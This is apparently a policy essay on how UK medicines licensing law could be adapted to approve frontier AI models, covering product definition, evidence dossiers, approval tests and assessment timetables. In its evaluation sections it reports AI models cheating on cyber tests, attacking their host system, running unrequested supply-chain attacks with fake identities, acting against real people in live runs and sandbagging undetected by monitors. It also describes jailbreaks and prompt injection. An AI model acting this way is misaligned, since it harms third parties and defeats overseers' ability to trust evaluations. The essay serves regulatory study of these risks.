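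**The model with its safeguards and access terms.** The regulator would approve a version of the model together with its filters, monitoring and rules on who may use it. This resembles a marketing authorisation, which covers a tablet along with its doses, warnings and whether patients need a prescription. Access terms could also follow the classes of medicine, with some capabilities open to everyone and the most dangerous open only to vetted specialists. The drawback is that developers often adjust their filters, so the law would have to specify which changes needed a new decision.

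**A particular application.** The regulator would approve a use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A memo from the AI Now Institute, based on a discussion among experts on AI and the FDA, found that FDA-style regulation carries over most directly to applications, because testers can check whether a product is safe and does what its seller claims. The memo warned that it may be impossible to identify every potential harm from an underlying model in advance, and suggested that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, might be a better example for regulating models. It still called for developers to document their models, including the training data, so that others could assess the applications.

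The memo's argument is convincing for recruitment software. An employer chooses the program and applicants bear the consequences, so a regulator can ask whether it treats them fairly. The argument works less well for the threats from frontier models that worry people most. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers will not seek approval for that use. The model can already help with the attack, so only a decision about the model or its safeguards can come before the harm.

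### One model under all three systems

Suppose a developer builds Alder, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The developer first offers it as an online service, with filters that block requests to attack other people's systems. A security company then pays to fine-tune Alder on records of past break-ins. A year later the developer publishes Alder's original weights for anyone to download. The choice of unit determines which of these steps would need a decision from the regulator.

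| Step | Weights | Model with safeguards and access terms | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered service | Yes, for the model without its filters | Yes, for the model and filters together | Only for businesses that build a regulated application on it |
| Fine-tuned version | Yes, if the law treats it as a new set of weights | Yes, unless the licence already allows this kind of fine-tuning | Only if the security company's tool is a regulated application |
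| Downloadable weights | No, because the weights have not changed | Yes, because the filters and access terms no longer apply | No, until someone builds a regulated application |

The most worrying result is in the last row. If approval covered only the weights, the developer could publish Alder without new approval, because the file would be the same. Yet publication increases the danger most, because anyone could then run the model without filters. The regulator could guard against this by assessing every model as though the developer were about to publish it, but it would then have to refuse some models that were acceptable as filtered services.

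Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the customer does not intend this, so the regulator has a reason to reassess the model. But the regulator could not assess every customer's version. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a small file of adjustments, so a law about weights would need to specify whether the combination counts as a new product.

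A licence covering both the model and its safeguards could allow customers to fine-tune Alder on condition that the developer kept the filters running, rejected certain kinds of training data and tested each new version before the customer used it. The regulator would approve and inspect this process, and would need to see an individual version only if it failed a test or gained a dangerous new ability.

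Application approval would restrict release the least here. The security company might need permission for its tool, but the original service and the published weights could reach the public without any decision about Alder itself.

Approval should cover a frontier model together with its safeguards and access terms, and developers should have to apply separately to publish the weights. Existing regulators could still control particular uses, as the MHRA already does when a developer sells software for diagnosing disease.

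### Wording the ban

No bill contains the following text, but an AI law that followed the pattern of regulation 46 might say:

1. Nobody may make a frontier model available to a person in the UK, free or for payment, or offer to do so, unless an authorisation is in force for that version and its safeguards.
2. Nobody may make an authorised model available except on the terms of its authorisation, including any terms on who may use it and whether they may download the weights.
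3. Nobody may store or run an unauthorised model for another person if they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that someone intends to make it available in breach of this law.
4. Nobody may train or modify a model, or pay someone else to do so, if they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that someone intends to make it available in breach of this law.

Clause 1 would cover free downloads, just as the medicines ban covers free samples. Clause 3 would apply to cloud computing companies and websites that host models, but would not punish a host that had no reason to suspect wrongdoing. Clause 4 would let developers train models that they intended to submit for approval.

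The main bans in regulation 46 do not apply to sales to people outside the UK and the European Economic Area, an exception that would be dangerous to copy in an AI law. A British developer could publish an unapproved model's weights for users in other countries, and people in Britain could soon obtain copies. A ban on publishing weights would therefore have to cover publication from Britain to anywhere in the world.

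The penalties would probably need changing too. The AI Now Institute argues that penalties must go far beyond current levels to affect the largest technology companies. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 offers a model, allowing fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The defence for licence holders with careless contractors would still be useful, for example when a business that resells access to a model secretly turns off its filters.

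### Use inside the developer's own company

A drug company can keep an unlicensed compound in its laboratory without breaching regulation 46, because it is not supplying the compound to anyone. An AI law with the same wording would let a developer use an unapproved model inside the company indefinitely.

This gap matters more for AI than for medicines. A compound in a locked cupboard affects nobody, but a model used inside a company can write software, operate other systems and, as happened during tests in 2026, break into other organisations' computers.

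An AI law could fill the gap by requiring permission at an earlier stage, just as drug companies need permission before a trial in people. A developer might need permission to connect a model with dangerous capabilities to the internet, or to let it work on important internal systems with little supervision. Requiring permission for every internal use would stop engineers from doing routine work and overwhelm the regulator with applications.

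### Access for researchers

A complete ban on supplying unapproved models would stop outside scientists, including those at the AI Security Institute, from testing them. The exemption for clinical trials suggests a solution. A developer could supply an unapproved model to named researchers for a stated purpose. There would be limits on what the researchers could do with it, and they would have to report anything dangerous they found.

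The law could also copy notifiable trials. A university that wanted to study how an approved model answers history questions might need only to notify the regulator. A team that wanted to remove a new model's safeguards and measure how much the model helped with making a biological weapon would need full approval.

Software companies often release "preview" or "beta" versions to large numbers of customers, and a developer could stretch such an exemption by calling this research. Limits on the number of users and a ban on advertising, as for specials, would make that harder.

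Specials themselves are a less suitable example, because a special that goes wrong usually harms one patient, who has a doctor monitoring them. A thief who copied a model that does not refuse to write attack code could use it against thousands of people. A security team might still have a good reason to ask for such a model, much as a doctor might ask for an unusual medicine, but any exemption would need strict security conditions as well as a named person in charge.

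### Services hosted abroad

Whether UK medicines law applies depends on where the customer is, so an American company that sells tablets to a patient in Leeds needs UK authorisation wherever its factory is. An AI law could likewise apply to any service that people in Britain can use, even if the developer runs the model on computers in another country.

Enforcement would depend on the developer. A large company with British staff and customers would have a lot to lose by ignoring the law, but a small one with neither might not care. The Online Safety Act again provides a precedent, because it lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, ask a court to order payment companies and internet providers to stop dealing with a service. Determined users could still get round a block by appearing to be in another country.

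Downloadable weights are harder to control. Once a foreign developer has published a model, a person in Britain can copy it within hours and run it without further contact with the developer. The ban could stop British companies from openly building services on it, but it would do little to prevent private use.

### What could replace pharmacists and wholesalers

The medicines ban works partly because tablets are physical objects that someone has to make and transport. Manufacturers and wholesalers need their own licences, and regulation 44 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* restricts who wholesalers may deal with. Inspectors can follow the records from one business to the next. Seizing a batch of illegal tablets prevents anyone from taking them, but seizing one copy of an AI model doesn't affect the other copies.

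Large models need powerful computers to serve many customers, so cloud companies could do some of the work that wholesalers do for medicines. The law could require them to check that a customer has authorisation before hosting a frontier model for public use. This would miss people who run smaller models on their own machines, and more people will be able to do so as models become more efficient. App stores and payment companies could also refuse to deal with unapproved services.

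Doctors and pharmacists add a human check. A doctor who knows the patient's history can decide that a licensed medicine is wrong for them, and a pharmacist may notice a dangerous dose or combination. The AI Now Institute describes doctors, and insurers who can refuse to pay, as a second line of defence when the regulator has been too lenient. It says the equivalent checks in AI are much less developed.

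Government departments and the NHS could refuse to buy unapproved AI systems, and insurers could refuse to cover companies that use them. For the most dangerous capabilities, a named professional could vouch for each user, as a prescriber does for a patient. That professional would need to risk a penalty for giving the wrong person access, but most countries, including Britain, do not license AI engineers and so could not strike them off.

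An AI developer that runs its model as an online service can do some of this checking itself. It can see each request as it arrives, refuse it and close the account, whereas a drug company doesn't see who takes its tablets. The regulator would have to make sure the developer used this power, because the developer may lose business each time it refuses a request. When people download the weights and run the model on their own computers, nobody can refuse their requests.

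## Choosing the evidence and the approval test

Once the law has defined the product, it must specify what evidence an applicant has to submit and what that evidence must prove. For a medicine, the applicant puts the evidence in the dossier, and the licensing authority assesses it against the test in regulation 58 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*.

### The five modules of the dossier

A company with a new drug normally makes a full application. The government's guidance, *Types of application for marketing authorisations (legal basis of applications)*, gives regulation 50 as the legal basis. The company arranges its evidence in five modules. Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on this format in 2000 so that a company could send much the same file to each of them. Only Module 1 differs by region.

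No regulator has asked for a dossier on a frontier model, but developers and government testers already produce much of what one might contain.

| Module | Contents for a medicine | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, and the proposed label, leaflet and summary for doctors | Details of the developer, and the proposed access terms and warnings |
| 2 | Summaries of the other modules, with expert overviews | The developer's argument that the release would be safe enough |
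| 3 | What the product contains, how the factory makes it and how long it keeps | A digital fingerprint of the weights, a record of the training and the measures against theft |
| 4 | Laboratory and animal studies | Capability evaluations in simulated environments |
| 5 | Clinical trials in people | Attacks on the safeguards by skilled testers, and trials with people who use the model |

Part of Module 3 would be easier for AI than for drugs. A drug manufacturer has to show that its millionth tablet matches its first, whereas an AI developer can check at once whether two copies of a model are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes. Modules 4 and 5 would be harder, because AI developers lack the kind of agreed methods that drug companies have for both.

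The clinical trials in Module 5 come in phases. Phase 1 finds a tolerable dose and measures how the body absorbs and gets rid of the drug. Phase 2 gives the first indication of whether the drug helps patients, but usually involves too few people to be conclusive. Phase 3, the large randomised comparison, shows whether a difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, and reveals the more common side effects.

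### What regulation 58 requires

The licensing authority may grant an application only if it thinks the applicant has "established the therapeutic efficacy" of the product, which means showing that it works for its proposed use. The authority must also think that the benefits outweigh the risks to the health of patients or the public, that the product's composition matches the dossier, and that the application meets the formal requirements.

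Because of the word "established", the authority cannot approve a drug if the trials leave it unclear whether it works.

The regulation sets no numerical threshold for the balance of benefits and risks, so assessors must use judgement. They may accept severe side effects from a drug that prolongs the lives of people with incurable cancer, but they would refuse a headache pill with the same effects. The regulation also does not require a new drug to be better than those already on sale.

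Because the regulation mentions the public, assessors can count some harm to people who never take the medicine. For example, they could consider whether a live vaccine might spread from the person who received it.

### What the Pfizer/BioNTech trial measured

The trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine is an example of evidence that can satisfy this test. According to *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*, the companies chose BNT162b2 from four candidates because it produced antibodies while causing fewer and milder reactions, such as fever. They then ran phases 2 and 3 as a single large trial.

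Researchers at 152 sites randomly assigned 43,548 volunteers aged 16 or over to receive two injections of either the vaccine or a placebo, 21 days apart. *From Bench to the Clinic* reports that volunteers could take part if they were healthy or had a stable chronic condition, such as HIV. The researchers excluded people who had already had COVID-19 or were taking drugs that suppress the immune system. According to *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*, about 42 per cent of participants were over 55 and 35 per cent were obese, so the trial included many people at higher risk from the disease.

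The main outcome was a confirmed case of COVID-19 that began at least seven days after the second dose. The researchers counted 8 cases among 17,411 people in the vaccine group (about one in 2,200) and 162 among 17,511 in the placebo group (one in 108). The risk was therefore about 95 per cent lower in the vaccine group, and this reduction is the vaccine's efficacy. The published calculation also allowed for how long each person was in the study. *Comprehensive Highlights of the Universal Efforts towards the Development of COVID-19 Vaccine* gives the formula as 100 × (1 − IRR), where IRR is the rate of cases in the vaccine group divided by the rate in the placebo group. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 90.3 to 97.6 per cent, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*.

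On the risk side, 27 per cent of the vaccine group and 12 per cent of the placebo group reported an adverse event. Most were mild or moderate. The investigators attributed four serious events, but no deaths, to the vaccine.

The researchers had monitored participants' safety for a median of only two months, so they could not tell how long protection would last or whether harm might appear later. The trial was also too small to reveal very rare side effects, and it offered little evidence about the groups it had excluded. Some of these gaps became harder to fill once the vaccine was available. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that vaccinating the placebo group would make a long-term blinded comparison impossible.

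Even so, assessors had a direct measurement of what they needed to know. They could compare people who were alike except for the vaccine, and the outcome measured was the disease itself.

### What a capability evaluation shows

AI testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they rarely measure the final harm and usually build a stand-in. For its Zero Energy test, AISI spent five months building a simulated company network without deliberately adding a way in. An AI agent started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take control of the company's research computers.

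Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra beat the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat the range.

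Some of the conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and a badly configured router let the agents reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. But AISI described the results as a minimum, because a bigger budget, better software tools or a human partner might have improved them.

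Success in such a test is good evidence that the model has the ability, at least under those conditions, but failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken in with more computing power or better tools. Toxicologists have a similar problem when an animal seems unharmed, so they raise the dose until harm appears. AI testers can raise the computing budget, and AISI has found that this changes how difficult a task an agent can solve.

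A high score can also be misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Common methods included searching online for solutions and attacking the system that hosted the model, according to The Decoder. A regulator would therefore need the full record of each run as well as the score.

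### Testing the safeguards

Testers often turn off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so they need a separate test of how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

AISI could bypass the protections of every system it had tested by December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes in one generation of models to several hours in the next, which the department called a roughly 40-fold improvement.

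Hours of expert effort is a useful measure, but it depends on the experts. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and at first thought that attackers could not use them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. If the testers had stopped at their first conclusion, they would have recorded a pass.

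### A randomised trial of whether AI helps novices

The nearest thing to a clinical trial of an AI model's dangers is a study of laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the skills needed to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Of 153 participants with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous content) turned off.

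The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks, using harmless stand-ins for a dangerous virus. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not the method, and made them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

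The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed it. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

The AI group did better on some secondary measures. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis that they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction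 in the success rate to more than doubling it.

The transcripts help explain why the models did not make more of a difference. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the assembly task they often got the DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it would not be enough for an approval. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish the core sequence, but so few participants finished that they calculate the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst risk from frontier models. The real task would be harder because it includes obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which participants did not have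 to do, but more skilled users might have got more help from the AI.

A regulator would need a different design. In drug research, a company that wants to show its product is no worse than another sets a margin in advance and must show that the true difference probably lies within it. An AI developer could also have to show that its model does not double a novice's chance of success. If about 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI and the model makes no difference, then by a rough calculation the trial would need about 600 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of ruling out a doubling. That is about eight times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

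Such a trial would also struggle to keep up with new releases. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while participants were still in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the last session. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology had already given a less reassuring account in its 2025 summary of AISI's work, reporting that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Without a published comparison as careful as this trial, it is hard to say how much of that success the AI caused.

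### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated supply-chain attacks

A model can also do harm that its user never asked for. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this before its public release by giving it a security task in a simulated environment and recording whether it attacked software outside the task. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other programs rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers and posted comments arguing against accurate security reviews.

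The test conditions affect what these figures mean. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for another route. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The main weakness of the results, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and acted differently.

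OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models the other way round. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, OpenAI recorded 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results may be right, since Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking task. But a developer that could choose its own scenarios could pick whichever of these tests favoured its model, so a regulator should choose at least some of the scenarios.

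Testing on the live internet would be more realistic, but it can harm people. In July 2026, during an evaluation with internet access, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Participants in a drug trial agree to the risk, but these people did not know that anyone was running a test.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and it never does anything dangerous. If each run independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *n* is large, this equals 5 per cent when *p* is approximately 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher, testers would see at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound.

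If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent. Over a million uses, that is still compatible with up to 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and at that price three million runs would cost about $500 million.

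The same limit applies to drugs. If none of the roughly 21,700 people who received the vaccine in the trial had a particular side effect, it could still have affected as many as one person in 7,200. But that bound would have been a useful guide to the risk for later patients, because they were broadly similar to the people in the trial and nothing was trying to cause the side effect.

Some users try to make an AI model fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of one set of attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and so failed 0.21 per cent of the time. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts and an 88 per cent chance in 1,000. A real attacker may do better by learning from each failure. Once an attack works, other people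 can copy it, and the model could then fail nearly every time, whatever its average in the test.

Attackers' tools also improve after a test ends. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that tested its safeguards in January would have no results for that attack. Capability evaluations have the same problem, because later software may let an old model carry out longer and harder tasks.

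The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated limits what its own alignment tests can show. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. A regulator therefore could not rely on those monitors to catch a model hiding its abilities, although the result does not show that Astra does this of its own accord. More runs would not help, because they would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

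Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A regulator could reduce the problem by using scenarios the developer has not seen and comparing test results with records of real use. AISI's Astra test drew on earlier incidents in this way, but AISI called finding new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

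### What could replace efficacy and the balance of benefits and risks

Medicines law requires proof of efficacy partly because patients cannot easily judge it. Someone who recovers after taking a tablet might have recovered anyway, and someone who takes a useless drug may miss out on one that works. Customers can judge much more easily how well an AI model works. A law firm that finds a model poor at checking contracts can stop paying for it, so the regulator has little reason to make the developer prove that the model is useful.

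But if the regulator looked only at risk, it would have no reason to approve anything. Some benefits also come from the same abilities as the dangers. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix the flaw or help a criminal exploit it. It is hard to see how an assessor could add up the value of better contracts, faster research and safer hospitals and weigh the total against the chance of a disaster.

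Parliament could make most of that judgement in advance by deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for having frontier models. The regulator would then check each model against that limit. British safety law already works partly this way for risks that industrial sites pose to people nearby. The Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most a member of the public should have to tolerate from a hazardous site. An AI law would also need limits for events that could harm thousands of people at once.

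Medicines law has a small precedent for keeping some risks out of the usual weighing of benefits against risks. If a medicine contains a genetically modified organism, regulation 58G requires the licensing authority to be satisfied that the application meets separate environmental safety rules, and to consult the bodies responsible for them. These rules apply in addition to the usual test, so a benefit to patients does not excuse a breach.

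The regulator should still consider benefits when it decides who gets access. If a developer wanted to give security companies a version of its model with fewer restrictions, it could explain what those companies would do with it and why the ordinary version was not enough. An assessor could then weigh the benefit against the added risk, because the group would be small and its purpose specific.

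### A capability threshold

The simplest approval test would be whether the model can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI already uses such thresholds internally. Under its rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber security if it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. That wording would suit a law because developers would have to show that a model falls below the threshold, and doubtful cases would be treated as above it.

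If a model passed, the regulator would know that capable testers with a stated budget and tools had tried and failed to bring out the dangerous ability. A pass would give good protection for as long as the result holds, because a thief or a careless customer cannot misuse an ability the model lacks. Of the tests discussed here, only this test fits an open-weight model well, although the testers would have to fine-tune the model and try again.

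Once the leading models exceed the threshold, however, they all fail the test. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level but released it in September, relying on stronger safeguards. If the law had used the threshold as the final test, the regulator would have had to refuse Astra and every later model with the same ability. Parliament might want this outcome for models that can help with biological weapons, because the ordinary public has little use for the most dangerous knowledge. In cyber security, refusal would also deprive defenders of the best tools. In most areas, a capability threshold is more useful for deciding which models to examine closely than for deciding which to approve.

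### A required level of safeguards

The regulator could instead allow a dangerous capability if the safeguards were strong enough. It might require that a government team with expert knowledge and full access to the service be unable to find a universal jailbreak within a set number of hours. It could also set a maximum delay between a dangerous request and the closure of the account.

A pass would show that breaking the safeguards took at least that much skilled effort on the date of the test. This wouldn't prove that the model is safe, but a regulator can check the result, compare it between companies and raise the required effort over time. The test would also give developers a reason to invest in better safeguards, and AISI's published figures suggest that large improvements are possible.

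The standard would need to be renewed regularly, since a new attack could suddenly invalidate an old result. It could also easily focus on misuse by customers and overlook what an agent might do unprompted. AISI noted that OpenAI's safeguards are designed to block attacks like Astra's, but said that isolating the model from other systems and monitoring it might also be necessary, and that both measures could become less reliable as models improve.

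The test would prove very little for open-weight models, because people can run them without the developer's filters. Developers can build a safeguard into the model itself by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI examined this method in biological models in October 2026 and found it effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

### A structured safety argument

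The third option is for the developer to explain why its particular release would be safe enough, which engineers call a safety case. British law requires one for offshore oil and gas installations. For AI, AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context".

Take Alder, the imaginary model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its developer might claim that offering Alder as a filtered service would not noticeably increase successful attacks on British organisations. To support this, it could argue that:

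- the filters stop most attempts to misuse the model, with results from outside testers as evidence;
- its staff would detect the remaining attempts and close the accounts before an attack succeeded, with records of practice exercises;
- nobody could steal the weights, with an independent security inspection;
- Alder does not attack systems on its own initiative, with tests in scenarios that the regulator chose.

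The regulator could accept the first three points, reject the fourth and tell the developer what was missing. This makes a safety case more flexible than a threshold. A developer with weaker filters might compensate by serving only vetted customers, and one whose model cannot write attack code might not need elaborate filters.

A successful safety case would show that the developer had given reasons for each claim and that the assessors found the evidence good enough, but not that the list of claims was complete. The developer writes the argument and has an interest in leaving out awkward possibilities, and assessors may find it easier to check the claims they are given than to notice missing ones. Assessors could also disagree about whether a clever argument was sound, which would make decisions less predictable than if they were based on a published pass mark.

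Drug assessors also read arguments, in the expert overviews of Module 2, but they can check them against trial results, such as the 8 cases in the vaccine group against 162 in the placebo group. An AI regulator would have less evidence to check an argument against. It therefore makes sense to combine the tests. A capability threshold would determine which models need a full dossier, safeguards would have to meet minimum standards, and a safety case would connect the evidence to the proposed release.

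No bill contains the following wording, but an AI version of regulation 58 might allow the regulator to grant an authorisation only if it thinks that:

1. the developer has established how far the model can carry out, or help a person carry out, each of a published list of dangerous tasks;
2. the model's safeguards and access terms meet the minimum standards and keep the risk to the public within the limits set by Parliament;
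3. the model and safeguards that the developer will release are the same as those it submitted for testing.

OpenAI had a good deal of evidence on the first condition when it released GPT-6 Astra, at least for cyber attacks. It could have proved the third with a fingerprint of the weights and a record of the filter settings. The second would have been harder to prove. AISI's figure of 29.2 per cent came from the model without its classifiers, so a regulator would also have needed to know how often Astra completed the same attacks with the classifiers switched on. Under a rule like regulation 58, OpenAI would have had to provide that rate before releasing the model.

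## Setting and staffing the assessment timetable

The law also has to set a deadline for the regulator to check a dossier. *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* allow 210 days for a medicine, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. A company that answers quickly can have a decision about six months after the assessment starts, while one that uses all the time it is allowed for answers may wait 16 months or more.

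### From submission to decision

The MHRA's *National assessment procedure for medicines* sets a fixed 210-day timetable for innovative medicines. These include drugs with a new active substance (one that no UK-authorised medicine has contained before), vaccines and other biological products. Most other applications are for versions of older drugs, and their timetable is also 210 days but has fewer fixed dates.

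The company should give the MHRA at least three months' notice that it plans to apply. Submission deadlines fall once a month so that the agency can fit its work around consultations with the Commission on Human Medicines (CHM). Staff then validate the application, checking that it is complete and in the right form. If the company corrects any mistakes promptly, the assessment clock starts 21 days after the deadline.

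Assessors have until Day 90 to go through the dossier, and may ask the CHM for advice. They then send the company a single list of questions and stop the clock. Some questions may be "major objections", which rule out approval unless the company resolves them. The company has up to six months to reply and can meet the assessors if it doesn't understand what they want. If it misses the deadline, the MHRA will propose to refuse the application, although the agency can grant more time in exceptional cases.

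Replies to the first list also have monthly deadlines. The clock restarts three days after the deadline, and the assessors have another 60 days. If the answers settle everything by Day 150, the MHRA makes its final checks and grants the licence. If minor problems remain, the MHRA sends a second list and stops the clock for up to three months. If a major objection remains, the CHM writes to the company instead.

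After the second reply, the assessors have until Day 210 to finish. They can send a third list about small points and stop the clock again for up to three months, but their own work must still fit into the 210 days. This last phase is shorter if the agency has already examined much of the evidence in a rolling review.

### What happens if the regulator is late

Regulation 58 requires the licensing authority to "take all reasonable steps" to decide within 210 days, starting the day after the company submits a valid application. The MHRA also has its own non-statutory target of 150 days for applications that need one round of questions. In a 2023 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that good applications would get 150 days and the rest would get the statutory 210.

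Regulation 58 sets no penalty for a late decision. The medicine is still illegal to sell on Day 211, because the ban in regulation 46 continues until the authority grants a licence. A late decision may not break the law if the authority took reasonable steps to be on time. The company could ask a court to make the authority decide, but the court would be unlikely to grant the licence itself.

The company's deadlines have more force. If it misses the deadline for supplying information that the MHRA asked for, the agency can refuse the application without consulting the CHM.

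The clock stop could also hide delay. The 210-day clock stops when the authority asks for information and restarts when the company supplies it, so an overworked regulator could meet almost any limit by asking more questions. The MHRA's fixed dates and consolidated lists of questions make this harder. An AI regulator should do the same, and publish the total time developers waited as well as the days it counted against its limit.

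### Refusal and review

*Schedule 11 Advice and representations* (2012) requires the regulator to consult the CHM, or another expert committee, before refusing approval on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy. If the committee thinks it may be unable to recommend approval, it writes to the company with a provisional opinion.

The company has 28 days to ask for a chance to respond, in writing or at a hearing. It then has up to six months to prepare its case, and the committee can extend this to a year. The licensing authority must take the committee's final advice into account but doesn't have to follow it. The authority must tell the company what the committee advised and why.

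After a refusal, the company has 28 days to ask for a review. It loses this right if it never put its case to the committee and the refusal followed the committee's advice. *Schedule 5 Review upon oral representations* requires a panel of at least two people, none of whom may work for ministers or have sat on the CHM in the past year. The company normally has three months to submit its arguments and can insist on a public hearing. The panel then has 60 days to report but can extend this deadline. It may consider new evidence only if that evidence counts against the product, so a company with better trial results has to apply again. The licensing authority considers the report and makes the final decision.

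When the MHRA grants a licence, it publishes a public assessment report that sets out the evidence and its reasoning, with commercial secrets removed. It does this within 30 days for a new active substance and 60 days for other medicines. The agency also reports on refusals once any appeal is over, but not on applications withdrawn before a decision. It releases very little about pending applications, according to Williams, Townsend and colleagues (2026) in *Life Sciences 2026*.

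An AI law could use much of this procedure, but copying the exception for withdrawn applications would be a mistake. A developer that expected a refusal could withdraw its model, and the public would never find out what the testers had found. The developer might still be using the model inside the company or offering it abroad. The regulator should therefore publish a short account of any serious danger it found, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

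The review would probably matter less than it does for medicines. A developer whose filters failed a test might be able to fix them in a few weeks and reapply, so it would have little reason to spend five months on an appeal over the old version. Review would still be important if the developer thought the test was unfair or the refusal political.

### Two calendars

Suppose the MHRA starts the clock for two medicines on 1 February 2027. The first company answers the MHRA's questions in 30 days and resolves every issue. The second takes the full six months to answer, then another three months to resolve the minor problems that remain.

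| Step | Quick application | Slow application |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 |
| First questions (Day 90) | 2 May 2027 | 2 May 2027 |
| Company replies | 1 June 2027 | 2 November 2027 |
| Clock restarts | 4 June 2027 | 5 November 2027 |
| Day 150 | 3 August 2027, approved | 4 January 2028, second questions |
| Company replies again | | 4 April 2028 |
| Clock restarts | | 7 April 2028 |
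| Day 210 | | 6 June 2028, approved |

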